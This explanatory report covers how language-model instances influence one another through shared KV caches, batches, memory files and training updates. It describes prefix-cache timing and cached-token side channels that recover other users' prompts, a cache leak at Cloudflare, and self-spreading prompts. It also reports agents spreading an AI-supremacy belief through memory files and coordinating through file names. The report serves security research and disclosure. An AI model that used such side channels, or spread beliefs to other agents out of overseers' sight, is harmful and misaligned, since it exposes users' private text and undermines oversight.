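# How AI model instances can influence one another through shared attention states and training updates

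## What has to be shared for one model instance to influence another?

A large language model is a program that continues text, one small piece at a time. Companies run these models on servers with many graphics processors, where one model handles many conversations at once. An instance is one running copy of a model, or one conversation or task that the copy handles. Customers whose requests share a server are called its tenants, and they usually don't know about one another. Training can also be shared. Several hospitals may each compute changes to a common model without pooling their records, and a developer may train a new model on text that an older one generated.

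What happens in one model instance can sometimes affect another. The model itself is the most obvious thing instances share, but they don't influence each other through it, at least while people are only using it. This is because of what the model computes and what the server keeps afterwards.

### How a model computes

Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers, and sends the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer changes the vectors in a way that depends on its weights, which are numbers set during training. A large model has billions of weights. After the last layer, the model outputs a probability for every possible next token. The server picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

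Most current language models are transformers, a design whose central part is the attention layer. Here each token's vector draws on the vectors of earlier tokens; everywhere else in the stack, each token goes through on its own. The attention layer multiplies every token's vector by three matrices of weights and so obtains three new vectors, a query, a key and a value. Roughly speaking, the query encodes what sort of earlier token matters at this point, the key encodes what a token offers for matching, and the value carries the content that moves across when the match is good. The formula is

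Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

where Q, K and V stack up the queries, keys and values of all the tokens, and d is the number of entries in a key. The product QKᵀ scores every query against every key: multiply the entries pairwise, then add. Dividing by √d keeps the scores moderate. Softmax turns them into positive shares that add up to 1, by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total. A model that generates text also leaves out, for each token, everything that comes after it.

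Take a text of three tokens and keys with four entries, so that √d is 2. Let the third token have the query (2, 0, 1, 1), and let the three keys be (1, 0, 0, 0), (1, 0, 1, 1) and (0, 1, 0, 0). The raw scores are 2, 4 and 0, and after division 1, 2 and 0. Softmax turns these into shares of about 0.24, 0.67 and 0.09. If the three values are (10, 0), (0, 10) and (10, 10), the layer's output for the third token is

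0.24 × (10, 0) + 0.67 × (0, 10) + 0.09 × (10, 10) ≈ (3.3, 7.6)

which is mostly the second token's content.

When a model processes a new token, the keys and values of earlier tokens don't change, because no token attends to later ones. The server stores them in the KV cache to avoid recomputing them. This cache can take up a lot of memory in a long conversation. It is an instance's working state, in the sense that it holds what the attention layers have computed from the conversation so far.

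### What an instance can write to

Two people who put different questions to the same model use the same three matrices in every attention layer. Yet Q, K and V in each calculation come from one person's tokens alone, and the formula has no term through which a number from the other conversation could enter. The server reads the weights, multiplies, and leaves them exactly as it found them. A million instances can run the same attention layers and pass nothing through them, much as a million readers of the same printed dictionary pass no notes through it. (Some experimental designs do adjust part of their weights while answering. The argument does not cover those.)

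Requests do write to the KV cache. If someone could replace the second token's stored value in the example, (0, 10), with (10, 0), the output would move from (3.3, 7.6) to about (10, 0.9), even though the query, the keys, the shares and all the weights stayed the same. Normally a cache belongs to one conversation, so the change would not affect any other. Under prefix caching, however, a server reuses a stored cache for any new request that begins with the same tokens as an earlier one, so the changed value could affect those requests too.

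Finally, training changes the weights. It starts from a loss, a number that measures how far the model's output is from the desired one. The gradient measures how steeply the loss rises or falls as each weight changes, and training moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Suppose a model multiplies its input by a single weight, w = 0.5. A participant trains it on an example whose input is 2 and whose right answer is 3. The model outputs 1, so the squared error is 4 and the gradient is 2 × 2 × (1 − 3) = −8. With a step size of 0.05, w rises by 0.4 to 0.9. The model now outputs 1.8 for the participant's example, which is closer to 3. But someone else who enters 10 into the same model now gets 9 instead of 5, even if they have never heard of the participant.

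An update is a change of this kind, usually computed from gradients. In federated averaging, a server averages updates from many participants and applies the result to a shared model. Every copy of that model is then slightly influenced by each participant's data, which is both the purpose of the method and the source of its risk.

One model instance can influence another only through shared state that one can write to and the other's computation later reads, and few kinds of state meet this condition.

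| What instances share | Who can write to it | How long a write lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, in ordinary use | Nobody | – |
| A batch: requests that a server computes together in one pass | Every request in the batch | One pass |
| KV cache entries that a server keeps for reuse | The request that created them, or an intruder | Until the server discards them |
| Hidden states or KV caches that models hand to each other on purpose (latent communication) | The sending model | As long as the receiving model keeps them |
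| Memory files, message boards, code repositories | Any agent or person with write access | Until someone edits or deletes the entry |
| Weights, in training | Whoever sends updates or supplies training data | Until someone retrains the model or restores an older copy |

Unlike the other kinds of sharing, batching is not meant to pass information between requests. In principle, the server computes each request separately, but whether it does so in practice depends on details of the hardware and the model's design.

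### Leaks, altered answers and altered weights

"Influence" covers three effects, and they call for different evidence and different defences.

One instance can leak information to another. A tenant learns something about another tenant's prompt, perhaps through a side channel (an unintended observable such as response time). Both tenants still get the same answers they would have got without the leak. The trace may disappear within moments, when the server clears its memory, but the tenant who the information reached still has it.

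One instance can also alter another's answer, so that the words one person receives depend on something a stranger did. The alteration directly lasts only as long as the state that caused it, which is a single pass for a batch or the lifetime of an entry for a cache. Text can make the effect last longer. The model rereads an altered sentence at every later turn of the conversation, and if an agent copies the sentence into a file, the next session starts from it too.

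Altering the weights has the widest and most lasting effect of the three. The change reaches every instance that loads the new weights, including in conversations that begin months after whoever made the change has gone. Clearing caches or restarting servers does not undo it, so the developer has to notice that something is wrong and then either restore an earlier copy of the weights or train the change away.

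*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) points out that a program that performs badly leaves its customer with evidence, in the form of wrong outputs, whereas a leak generally leaves no sign. Altered weights can be easy or hard to notice. A clumsy update makes the model visibly worse. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger, so it produces no wrong outputs until someone supplies that trigger.

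### Noninterference

Lampson was writing about time-sharing computers, which ran many customers' programs side by side. A customer gives confidential data to someone else's service program and wants to be sure that the program cannot pass the data to its owner. Lampson named this the confinement problem and listed ways a program might leak the data. It could write a file or send a message. It could encode the data in the bill it issues, or in the pattern in which it opens and closes files that its owner is also trying to open. It could also vary its ratio of computing to disk access, so that another program on the same machine could read the data from changes in the machine's performance. This channel is noisy and perhaps very slow, but Lampson noted that a suitable code can send the data through it reliably as long as the program has any effect on performance.

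Lampson called such routes covert channels because nobody intended them to carry information. The term implies a program that sends information on purpose. A side channel uses the same mechanism but leaks information without a willing sender, which is the usual situation between two tenants of a language model.

Lampson argued that a confined program must be memoryless, meaning that it keeps nothing from one call to the next. A transformer with fixed weights meets this condition, because the probabilities it computes depend only on its weights and the tokens it receives. The software around it does not, because servers keep caches, queues and user memories to make the service faster or more convenient. Lampson's simplest remedy was total isolation, which forbids the confined program to call any other program. He rejected it as impractical because even the operating system's routine management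 of memory and processor time can leak information. An easier option, for a customer who can tolerate some leakage, is to limit how much information each covert channel can carry.

Nine years later, Goguen and Meseguer (1982) turned the intuition into a definition in *Security Policies and Security Models*. They describe a system as a machine whose state changes when users issue commands, and each user sees an output that depends on that state. A group of users G does not interfere with a group G′ if deleting all of G's commands from any sequence of commands, then running the rest, gives every member of G′ the same output as before. They apply this to a file that does not exist at the start. If the commands that create and change the file do not interfere with a certain user, that user will never find the file, no matter how others use those commands.

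For two instances A and B that receive the inputs a and b, noninterference of B with A comes down to one line:

output_A(a, b) = output_A(a, b′)  for every a, b and b′

B does not influence A if A's output stays the same whatever B's input is, including when B's commands are deleted. Language models pick their tokens partly at random, so for them the probabilities of A's possible outputs must stay the same. A difference between two runs could be due to chance, so it doesn't prove that B influenced A.

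Whether the equality holds depends on what counts as output. Goguen and Meseguer assume that their output function contains everything the system gives a user, and they leave aside whatever users may learn in other ways. Suppose a server returns the same words to A whether B typed b or b′, but returns them faster in one case. The equality holds if "output" means only the words, but fails if it includes the response time, which leaks information about B's prompt. A provider's claim that tenants are isolated from one another therefore means little unless the provider specifies which observables it covers.

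This equality fails in all three effects. In a leak, A is the attacker and uses the difference between b and b′ to learn about B. When B tries to alter A's answer, B is the attacker and chooses b for its effect on that answer. The same flaw may allow both attacks. If B's input is trained into the weights, the equality also fails for A's later requests, even if B never sends another one.

The condition is also directional, since B may interfere with A while A has no effect on B. This is often desirable. A developer's training run should change what customers see, for example, though customers' prompts should not affect what other customers see.

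Noninterference implicitly assumes that the system's initial state holds nothing sensitive, according to Purdue University's *Noninterference*, a set of lecture slides on the 1982 paper. A language model's weights are part of that initial state, and they may well hold sensitive information, such as a private address from the training data. A model that recites the address to everyone who asks does not violate noninterference between its users. The condition also does not measure harm. A request that shifts a probability for another request in its batch by only the last decimal place violates it, and so does an agent that sends another agent a helpful message. Agents that work together are supposed to interfere with one another, so the question for them is which channels the interference may use and who can watch those channels.

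### Contagion by text

Most of the literature on how misbehaviour might spread from one AI system to another like an infection concerns messages. In *Psychopathia Machinalis*, Watson and Hessami (2025) sort 32 malfunctions of AI systems along seven axes, in the style of a psychiatric manual, and stress that the comparison is an analogy. One entry, "Contagious Misalignment Syndrome", is the rapid spread of misalignment (behaviour that departs from what a system's makers or users intend) or adversarial conditioning among interconnected AI systems. It is one of only two entries they rate as a critical risk to the wider system, though the ratings are presumptions not based on measurement.

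Watson and Hessami illustrate this with a 2024 experiment in which Cohen, Bitton and Nassi wrote a prompt that copied itself from one email assistant to the next, on GPT-4 and Gemini, and extracted data as it went. The prompt spread through ordinary text that one assistant wrote and another read, without shared attention layers or gradients. It could have spread even if the assistants had run on different continents with different weights. Watson and Hessami also list "compromised updates" beside "viral prompts" among the factors behind the syndrome, but their table of observed cases contains no example of a compromised update spreading misalignment.

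Another entry, "Cross-Session Context Shunting", is closer to the case of shared servers. It describes data from one user's session leaking into another's and attributes this to implementation bugs in multi-tenant systems. Its example is a March 2023 fault that let some ChatGPT users see the titles of strangers' conversations and, in rare instances, partial credit card details. The fault lay in the use of Redis, a general-purpose data store that many websites use as a cache. The data leaked through conventional software, and no model's weights changed.

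Watson and Hessami also tested whether people could apply their categories. Twelve volunteers each matched 20 short case descriptions to one of three possible diagnoses, and on average they agreed with the most common choice 83.8% of the time. This is some evidence that the labels are usable, but it isn't evidence about contagion, because none of the cases offered Contagious Misalignment Syndrome as an option.

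*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence on contagion by text. It studies ideas that lead an agent to pass them on. In one setting, six agents worked on a coding project for 30 turns each. One agent's system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation, contained a belief and an urge to spread it. The beliefs ranged from a love of whales to the supremacy of AI over humans. To find prompts that spread well, the researchers had another language model rewrite candidates over many generations and scored each one by how many agents adopted its belief.

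At first the infected agent could only send direct messages, while the others could also write files, including a memory file. Before the end, the researchers warned each agent that its context was about to disappear and gave it one last turn to write to its memory file. They counted an agent as infected only if its final memory file clearly advocated the belief. By that standard, the AI supremacy prompt spread among agents running on DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Benign beliefs spread more easily than harmful ones. When the infected agent could reach only one other agent, which would then have had to convince the rest, few of the others adopted the belief.

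No weights changed in this experiment. The belief outlasted the agent's context because it was stored in the memory file. In a second setting, where a chain of agents met briefly and lost their context between sessions, the beliefs again survived because they led agents to write them into memory and configuration files. An effect on answers can therefore last a long time without any change to the model, as long as later sessions read the file. Deleting the file ends the effect, but it would not undo a bad training update.

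Agents in the incidents of 2026 also reportedly influenced one another through text and shared files. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026) describes agents that left one another messages in file names and coordinated through public code repositories.

Papadopoulos and colleagues consider the risk real but limited for now, partly because a brief warning in an agent's system prompt was enough to make it almost immune. This defence works because a message reaches the model as text, which it can check against its instructions. It does not work against a tampered cache entry or a poisoned update, because these change the numbers the model uses to do the checking.

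## What can a shared cache reveal about another user's prompt?

When a server reuses one user's KV cache for another user's request, the second user gets a faster reply. Anyone who sends a long text and gets an unusually fast reply can infer that someone else sent the same text before. The reuse leaks this information without changing the words of the reply.

### How prefix caching finds a match

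*The Early Bird Catches the Leak* (2024) explains that two requests with the same opening produce identical keys and values for that opening, because no token attends to later ones. The same word gets different keys and values when the text before it differs. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *I Know What You Asked*, give the example "How do you do?", where the two occurrences of "do" have different cache entries. The server can therefore reuse a word's cache entry only if everything before the word matches too.

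vLLM, a widely used open-source program for serving language models, does this with hashes. A hash function turns any input into a short code. The same input always gives the same code, and different inputs practically never do. The server cuts the prompt into blocks, by default of 16 tokens, and computes a code for each block from the block's tokens and the previous block's code. Addagada (2026), in *Governing the KV Cache*, writes this as

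h₀ = H(tokens of block 0)

hⱼ = H(hⱼ₋₁, tokens of block j)

Because the codes form a chain, hⱼ stands for the whole text up to the end of block j. For each new request, the server computes the codes in order and looks for each one among the stored blocks. It stops at the first code it can't find, reuses the stored blocks before that point and computes the rest.

Suppose Alice sends a prompt of 100 tokens, and Bob later sends one that shares only its first 40 tokens. Blocks 0 and 1 cover tokens 1 to 32 and match. Block 2 covers tokens 33 to 48, and its code is different because the prompts differ at token 41. The server therefore reuses 32 tokens and starts computing at token 33, although the next eight tokens are also the same. Even if the two texts become identical again at token 60, the later blocks won't match, because each block's code also depends on the blocks before it. SGLang, another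 open-source serving program, stores prompts in a tree and can match all 40 tokens.

### What a quick reply gives away

A model has to process the whole prompt before it can produce the first token of its reply, but a cache match lets the server skip the matching part. Addagada timed a 7-billion-parameter model on an A100, a common data-centre graphics processor, using prompts that shared their first 2,119 tokens. The first token of the reply took 149.6 milliseconds without the cache and 32.8 with it.

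An attacker with an ordinary account can observe this difference by sending a text, asking for a one-token reply and timing it. If the reply is fast and the attacker has never sent that text before, somebody else probably has. Many providers also charge less for cached tokens and report with each reply how many tokens were cached, in which case the attacker doesn't need to time anything.

Each such test shows whether someone who shares the cache has recently sent a text that begins the same way as the tested text. The result doesn't identify the sender, but it can still be useful. Sun, Cai and colleagues (2026) point out in *KeyPooling* that someone with a system prompt supposedly leaked from a company could use the test to check whether the prompt is genuine and in use.

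### Guessing a prompt piece by piece

Attackers have to ask many such questions to recover a text they don't know. They start from an opening they do know, add a guess, and check whether the match has grown longer. If it has, they keep the guess and move on to the next piece. This takes far fewer attempts than guessing the whole text at once. If a secret has eight words and each is one of four possibilities, there are 4⁸ = 65,536 combinations, but an attacker who can check each word separately needs at most 8 × 4 = 32 guesses.

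This is harder with larger blocks, since a block matches only if every token in it is right. With a vocabulary of 152,000 tokens, there are about 10⁸³ possible blocks of 16 tokens, so nobody can guess a block of free text blindly. According to Addagada, the token-by-token attack in *The Early Bird Catches the Leak* relied on blocks of a single token, which vLLM no longer allows.

Large cache blocks protect templated prompts much less than free-form ones. If an application always sends "Show transactions for account" followed by a number, an attacker who knows the template only has to guess the number. There are 10⁸ possible eight-digit numbers, but an attacker can check whether someone has asked about one particular account with a single request.

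Wu and colleagues showed that an attacker can guess another user's prompt piece by piece on a server that matches cached text one token at a time. They attacked a copy of SGLang running a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on one A100. SGLang's scheduler serves the waiting requests with the longest cached match first, so the researchers could use the order of the replies instead of their timing. The attacker's own language model proposed likely next tokens, and the request with the correct token was answered before the others.

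The reported success rates averaged 95% for attackers who knew nothing about the prompts, 98% for attackers who knew the user's input and wanted the template around it, and 99% for attackers who knew the template and wanted the input. These rates count partial recoveries as successes. Complete recoveries were less common, especially for fill-in templates from an online marketplace, which contained emojis, typos and stray symbols.

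| Prompts in the test | Whole prompt recovered, nothing known beforehand | Part recovered | Nothing recovered | Whole input recovered, template known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 instructions | 899 | 101 | 0 | 997 |
| 153 role-play prompts | 120 | 33 | 0 | 151 |
| 180 fill-in templates | 56 | 102 | 22 | 170 |

Without prior knowledge, a prompt took between about 1,500 and 4,800 guesses on average, depending on the dataset, not counting the filler requests the attacker also had to send. Rare words accounted for most of the guesses. Over 90% of tokens took fewer than ten, but the token "Frank" in a question about the Frankish Kingdom took 4,093. With some background knowledge, the same token took 24. In one fitness template, 60 requests were enough to find a user's gender, age, weight and height.

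The conditions favoured the attacker, though. The attacker knew how the server scheduled requests, and every request reached the one processor that held the victim's cache. A large cloud service might send a request to a different machine. The attack also recovered less of each prompt once there were more than 200 simulated users, because their requests filled the memory and the server discarded the victim's entry sooner. Each user sent only 40 requests every three hours, so 200 users together sent less than one request per second.

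### Commercial services

In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested 17 commercial providers for the timing leak in September and October 2024. They used one account as the victim and another as the attacker. The victim sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters, and the attacker then timed the reply to a prompt that began with the same first 4,750 letters. For comparison, the attacker also timed replies to entirely new random prompts. They collected 250 timings of each kind and tested whether both sets came from the same distribution, using a very strict threshold (a p-value below 10⁻⁸, divided further to allow for repeated tests). Their null hypothesis is in effect noninterference with response time as the output, meaning that nothing the victim sends changes how long the attacker waits.

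They detected caching at eight providers, seven of which shared caches between unrelated customers. OpenAI was among the seven because of one of its embedding models, which turn text into vectors for uses such as search. Its chat model GPT-4o mini shared caches only within an organisation, as did Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, and both companies' documentation said so. The fastest replies were almost always cache hits, but many hits were too slow to distinguish from misses. With short prompts or short shared openings, the timing difference disappeared.

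The timings also showed that tokens in OpenAI's embedding model attend only to earlier tokens, a design detail OpenAI had not published. The model reused cached results for a text's opening even when the rest of the text differed, which would be impossible if tokens also attended to later ones.

Gu and colleagues also tried to extract prompts token by token, but failed. They could not reliably detect a single additional cached token, and one wrong token invalidates every later guess. They also could not repeat a measurement to check it, because the server caches the attacker's guess, so the second attempt may be fast even if the guess was wrong.

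A negative result in this audit doesn't prove that a provider had no cache. For instance, DeepSeek's service, which kept each user's cache separate, reported cached tokens, but its response times showed no difference. After the researchers disclosed their findings, at least five providers made changes, such as ending global cache sharing or correcting their documentation.

OpenAI and Anthropic now both say that different organisations do not share caches. OpenAI said this when it announced prompt caching and repeats it in *Prompt Caching 101*, and Anthropic says it in its documentation page *Prompt caching*. Sun and colleagues tested three unnamed providers in 2026 and found that two kept caches separate between accounts or workspaces. At the third, two teams that used the same conversation identifier seemed to read the same cache, but the researchers did not vary the identifier to confirm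 that it was the cause.

Current caching rules also make piecewise guessing harder. Anthropic stores an entry only at points that the developer marks or the system chooses, such as the end of a message, and OpenAI does much the same for GPT-5.6 and later models. An attacker who has guessed only half a message therefore gets no cache hit. They can still check whether a complete text they already have is in the cache, and they have plenty of time to do it. OpenAI's entries last at least 30 minutes by default, or 12 hours if the developer pays more. Anthropic's last five minutes or an hour, and each use renews them.

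An organisation can be a company whose app serves many thousands of people through one account, and the provider sees them all as one customer. OpenAI advises developers to give each of their own customers a separate cache key, partly to prevent what it calls "cache-hit probing", in which someone submits candidate prompts and watches for hits.

### Resellers that merge their customers' caches

Relays, also called gateways, create the same problem on a larger scale. They forward requests to many model providers and pay the providers' bills. Each customer logs in to the relay separately, but the relay often uses a single provider key for all of them, so they share a cache. Sun and colleagues call this key pooling.

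They test for it with four requests. Alice sends a new random text, Bob sends the same text from a different account, Alice repeats it, and finally Bob sends something unrelated. After each request, they record how many cached tokens the provider reports. If Bob can read Alice's entry, the counts might be 0, 1408, 1408, 0. If the relay keeps the two users' caches separate, they would be 0, 0, 1408, 0. Alice's repeat confirms that the entry still exists, and Bob's unrelated text that the service doesn't report a hit for everything.

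The researchers set up five open-source gateways with two customers sharing one provider key. All five leaked with both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. None chose provider keys by customer by default, so an operator has to configure that separation.

OpenRouter, a commercial relay that reports handling more than 200 trillion tokens a month, also leaked. On one route, Bob read Alice's cache in all five trials when both used OpenRouter's keys, but in none of five when each supplied their own provider key. The researchers selected 28 popular closed models on OpenRouter and found reads between accounts for 12 and none for one. Tests of another 11 were inconclusive, and four models went untested. The 12 models carried about a third of the traffic of all 28, but the share exposed could be different because the results come from one pair of accounts and may differ between routes.

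Providers only cache prompts above a minimum length, which is 1,024 tokens for OpenAI's recent models and 512 for Anthropic's newest ones. This minimum doesn't always protect short private messages, because coding agents such as Claude Code and Cursor put long, publicly known instructions before the user's request. All 17 sets of instructions that Sun and colleagues examined were longer than 1,024 tokens, so an attacker can copy one to reach the minimum and then guess the private text that follows.

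On one commercial relay route, the researchers recovered an eight-word secret of the kind described above, with four known options for each word. This took 128 requests, plus 130 to set up the secret and check that the signal came from the victim. Their own guesses also left traces in the cache, so they ran a second, nearly identical conversation that the victim never touched and compared the two. The route reported the exact number of cached tokens, whereas some other routes rounded it to multiples of 128.

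With eight options per word, they abandoned both attempts because in each one a request missed the cache even for the opening they already knew. With 2,048 options per word, the same method would take 98,370 requests to recover eight words. They found no commercial service where they could reliably recover arbitrary text.

### Caches that reuse more than openings

Private text at the start of a prompt normally protects whatever follows it. In retrieval-augmented generation, a program searches a collection of documents and inserts relevant passages into the prompt, often after a user's own instructions or history. Two users may receive the same passage, but a prefix cache finds no match for it if their prompts begin differently. *Agent-Assisted Side-Channel Attacks on Non-Prefix KV Cache in RAG* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured this with a 300-token document. Guessing the document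 correctly shortened the wait by 17.68 milliseconds if the attacker also knew the text before it, and by 0.06 milliseconds, too little to detect, if not.

Some newer software, such as LMCache, drops this protection to run faster. It stores passages in fixed-size chunks and reuses them wherever they appear in a prompt. Tokens that don't fill a whole chunk must be recomputed, so the response time depends on how many are left over. The researchers report that they could infer the exact length of a victim's hidden text from these response times. They then guessed its content token by token, working backwards from the boundary with the shared passage.

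A correct guess changed the timing by about 104 milliseconds, much more than in the prefix attack. Recovery took as few as 63 requests per token and succeeded up to 100% of the time when the attacker had a limited set of possibilities to search. These are best-case results from the researchers' own server, and they don't show how often the attack would work on a commercial service.

### How much a busy server hides

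Other people's requests make response times less predictable, which makes cache hits harder to tell from misses. *Characterizing Contention-Induced Reliability Collapse in KV-Cache Timing Side Channels* (Abu Bakar, 2026) measures this effect on a vLLM server that real users were also using. It divides the difference between the average times for hits and misses by their spread. This ratio was 0.78 without extra load and fell to 0.21 when two programs sent additional requests. Using four or eight programs made no statistically detectable further difference. On a second vLLM setup with two machines, the ratio fell from 3.42 to 0.51. Two tests with SGLang were inconclusive.

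In another experiment, Abu Bakar compared pairs of requests, one sent before the server had cached the text and one after. The cached request was faster in 69.5% of pairs without extra load. When extra requests overlapped with about 60% of the measuring time, this fell to 52.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Abu Bakar calculated that a majority vote over nine pairs would be right 89.5% of the time without the extra load and 56.2% of the time with it.

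Errors of this size make guessing a prompt piece by piece unworkable. An attacker who had to make 20 such decisions in a row would get them all right about 11% of the time without the extra load, and about once in 100,000 attempts with it. A real attacker would do worse, because matching one more token saves far less time than matching a whole cached prompt, and because repeated guesses contaminate the cache.

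Load is less of an obstacle to someone who only wants to know whether a long, known text is in the cache. Gu and colleagues audited services that were handling ordinary commercial traffic and still found a clear timing difference with 5,000-token prompts, probably because a long match saves enough time to be distinguishable from noise. Sun, Cai and colleagues used cached-token counts, which are exact even under load when the server reports a hit, although a busy server may discard an entry sooner or send a request to a different machine.

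Recovering a stranger's free text therefore remains a laboratory result that depends on a server with little other traffic or on unusually precise token counts. But wherever strangers share a cache, an attacker can feasibly check whether someone sent a known text, or which of a few possible entries they put in a known form. Among OpenAI and Anthropic customers, the most exposed are those who reach the models through a relay or app that doesn't separate its users' caches, and they usually can't tell whether their caches are separate.

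## Can a shared cache change another instance's answers?

A prefix cache that works as intended changes how quickly a reply arrives but not its content. If Alice and Bob send prompts with the same opening and the server reuses Alice's keys and values for Bob, those numbers are the same ones Bob's request would have produced. Bob's instance reads state that Alice's request wrote, but anyone who sent that opening would have left the same entry.

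Rounding is a small exception. Processors keep a limited number of digits, so the last digits of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. A server may add numbers in a different order when it fills a cache than when it computes the whole prompt from scratch.

Otherwise the argument holds as long as the server fetches the entry that belongs to the request, the same model computed that entry, the same text came before it, and nobody has changed it since. Each of these conditions has failed in experiments or in a commercial service.

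### The Cloudflare incident

Cloudflare runs openly available language models for developers through Workers AI. Between 27 August and 9 September 2026, 155 responses from one of these models, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, contained data from other customers' requests. Cloudflare's *Cross-request KV cache exposure in the GLM-5.3 Workers AI model* (2026) attributes this to a configuration mismatch that triggered a bug in SGLang.

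Cloudflare splits the work of answering a prompt between prefill servers, which process the prompt and compute its KV cache, and decode servers, which generate the reply. Cloudflare's *Building the foundation for running extra-large language models* explains that a request goes first to a prefill server and then to a decode server, along with information on how to fetch the cache. This split lets the company tune and scale the two groups of servers separately.

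The servers keep the cache in pages, which are fixed-size pieces of memory on the graphics processor. When a request ends, the software makes its pages available to other requests without erasing them, and the next request writes over the old contents. Serving programs commonly work this way because it is faster, according to KIberblick's *GLM-5.3 auf Workers AI gab Fremddaten aus* (2026), an article on a German site for IT professionals. This is safe as long as every request fills a page before reading it.

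Cloudflare had set GLM-5.3's context window, the maximum length of text the model can handle, to 1,048,576 tokens, but the cache on the prefill servers had room for only 681,280, or roughly half a million English words. Memory is scarce with models of this kind, and Cloudflare's *Smaller, faster, safer* describes how the company compresses caches and weights to make them fit. Cloudflare knew about the mismatch before launch but expected SGLang to reject prompts too long for the cache with an error. Its tests checked status codes and whether replies streamed properly, but not whether the replies were correct.

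SGLang marked the longer prompts as rejected and replaced each with a one-token placeholder. But a later check tested only whether a request had finished, not whether SGLang had rejected it, so the request still went to a decode server. The prefill server had written one page for the placeholder, but the decode server read all the pages it had reserved for the original prompt. With 64-token pages, for example, a 700,000-token prompt needs 10,938 pages, and 10,937 of them would still have contained whatever earlier requests had left there.

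The model processed these leftover keys and values as if they came from the customer's prompt. The attention formula uses whatever keys and values the server supplies, without any check on where they came from. The server returned a fluent reply about someone else's material, with a success status code.

The incident therefore both leaked strangers' text to a customer and altered that customer's answer, which depended on the strangers' text instead of the prompt. Because the weights never changed, Cloudflare could stop the problem by correcting the configuration and the software, but it could not undo the disclosures in the 155 responses.

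Gadi Evron of the security company Knostic reported the problem on 8 September. According to Digital Matters' *Cloudflare Workers AI Leak* (2026), Cloudflare declared an incident the next day, reproduced the leak within 25 minutes, and withdrew the model from public use until it had a fix in place that evening. The public notice, preserved in IsDown's *Cloudflare Workers AI increased errors* (2026), mentioned only increased errors. Cloudflare published its full account almost seven weeks later, without stating whether it had told the affected customers.

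KIberblick notes that another SGLang user had reported the same bug on 6 July, but as a fault that produced nonsense. The leak did leave evidence, but it looked like an ordinary model error until someone recognised the text as another person's. Lampson's observation that leaks, unlike wrong outputs, leave no evidence therefore doesn't quite fit here.

Cloudflare found no sign that anyone had exploited the bug, and the requests looked like normal use of long prompts. An attacker who knew about it could have sent very long prompts to collect leftover data, though probably with little control over whose data came back. To prevent a repeat, Cloudflare enlarged the prefill cache to about 2.04 million tokens, nearly twice the context window, and added a check that compares the two sizes before each model release. The repaired SGLang rejects overlong prompts before any data moves between machines.

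### Writes that arrive too late

On the day Cloudflare published its account, the SGLang team described a related class of faults. Suppose Alice cancels a request while a prefill server is still sending her keys and values to a decode server. The decode server frees her pages and gives them to Bob. The rest of Alice's data then arrives and overwrites part of Bob's cache.

A "use-after-free" is a bug in which software keeps using memory it has already released. The SGLang team calls its version of the bug "distributed use-after-free" because one machine releases the memory and another keeps writing to it.

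This is worse for Bob than the Cloudflare incident, which affected only people who sent extremely long prompts. Bob's prompt can be any length, and his request may have filled its pages correctly before Alice's data arrived. He could receive an answer to a mixture of his text and hers. If Alice cancelled on purpose, she could choose what to write, but she probably couldn't choose who received it.

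According to KIberblick, default SGLang configurations that separate prefill from decode had this weakness from early 2025. A single server that does both without transferring the cache does not have it. Releases in October 2026 fixed most of the problem, but the team left some corrections for a later version.

### Caches that don't record which model filled them

A server can also fetch a cache entry for the right text but get the wrong numbers, because a different model computed them. In *Preserving Provenance in Shared KV Caches for LLM Serving*, Song, Cao and colleagues (2026) examined how this happens when many servers share one cache.

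Each server checks its own prefix cache first, then the shared store if it finds no match. The server's own cache normally distinguishes between requests for different versions of a model. Such versions are common. A company may add an adapter, a small set of trainable weights, to a frozen model for one customer, run some copies with less precise weights to save memory, or replace the weights gradually, so that old and new copies run side by side for a while. Each change can produce different keys and values for the same text.

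Song and colleagues write KV(x, c) for the state that a server computes for the text x under the configuration c, and Key(x, c) for the label under which it stores that state. Safe reuse requires that

KV(x, c₁) ≠ KV(x, c₂)  ⟹  Key(x, c₁) ≠ Key(x, c₂)

so two configurations that produce different numbers must never use the same label. The researchers read the source code of three programs that connect vLLM to a shared store and found that all three violate this rule. The labels contain the text and some general facts about the model, such as its name, but not the adapter, the version of the weights or their precision. The server has this information and never passes it on.

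The researchers let one configuration fill the shared cache, then sent the same text to another. As a control, they ran the second configuration with the shared cache switched off. They also had it read entries it had written itself, to check that reuse alone wasn't causing any difference. In a first test with English and French adapters on the same model, all 30 prompts retrieved the other adapter's state, and 25 outputs changed.

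In other tests, models labeled reviews as positive or negative. To test adapters and weight versions, the researchers trained pairs that gave opposite labels, so any influence of one on the other would show up as a wrong answer.

| What differed between the two configurations | Reviews | Accuracy without the shared store | Accuracy with the other configuration's state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapter | 100 short reviews | 94% | 64% |
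| Adapter | 200 film reviews | 94.5% | 71.5% |
| Version of the weights, 0.5-billion-parameter model | 300 | 89.3% | 75.0% |
| Version of the weights, 32-billion-parameter model | 300 | 95.7% | 94.3% (could be chance) |
| Precision of the weights, 7-billion-parameter model | 200 | 97.0% | 97.0% |

The worst results came from a test on SGLang in which the model read cached numbers in a different format from the one the server had used to write them. Accuracy on reviews fell to about 47%, no better than guessing, and accuracy on reasoning problems fell to zero. vLLM's cache labels include the number format, so this error does not occur there.

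A further experiment varied how much of the prompt's cached state came from the wrong adapter. Accuracy fell from 92% with none to 76% with a quarter (33 tokens), then stayed about the same as the share rose to the whole prompt. Everything else stayed constant, so the cached state must have caused the loss. A small amount was enough because those tokens contained the instructions that determined the label.

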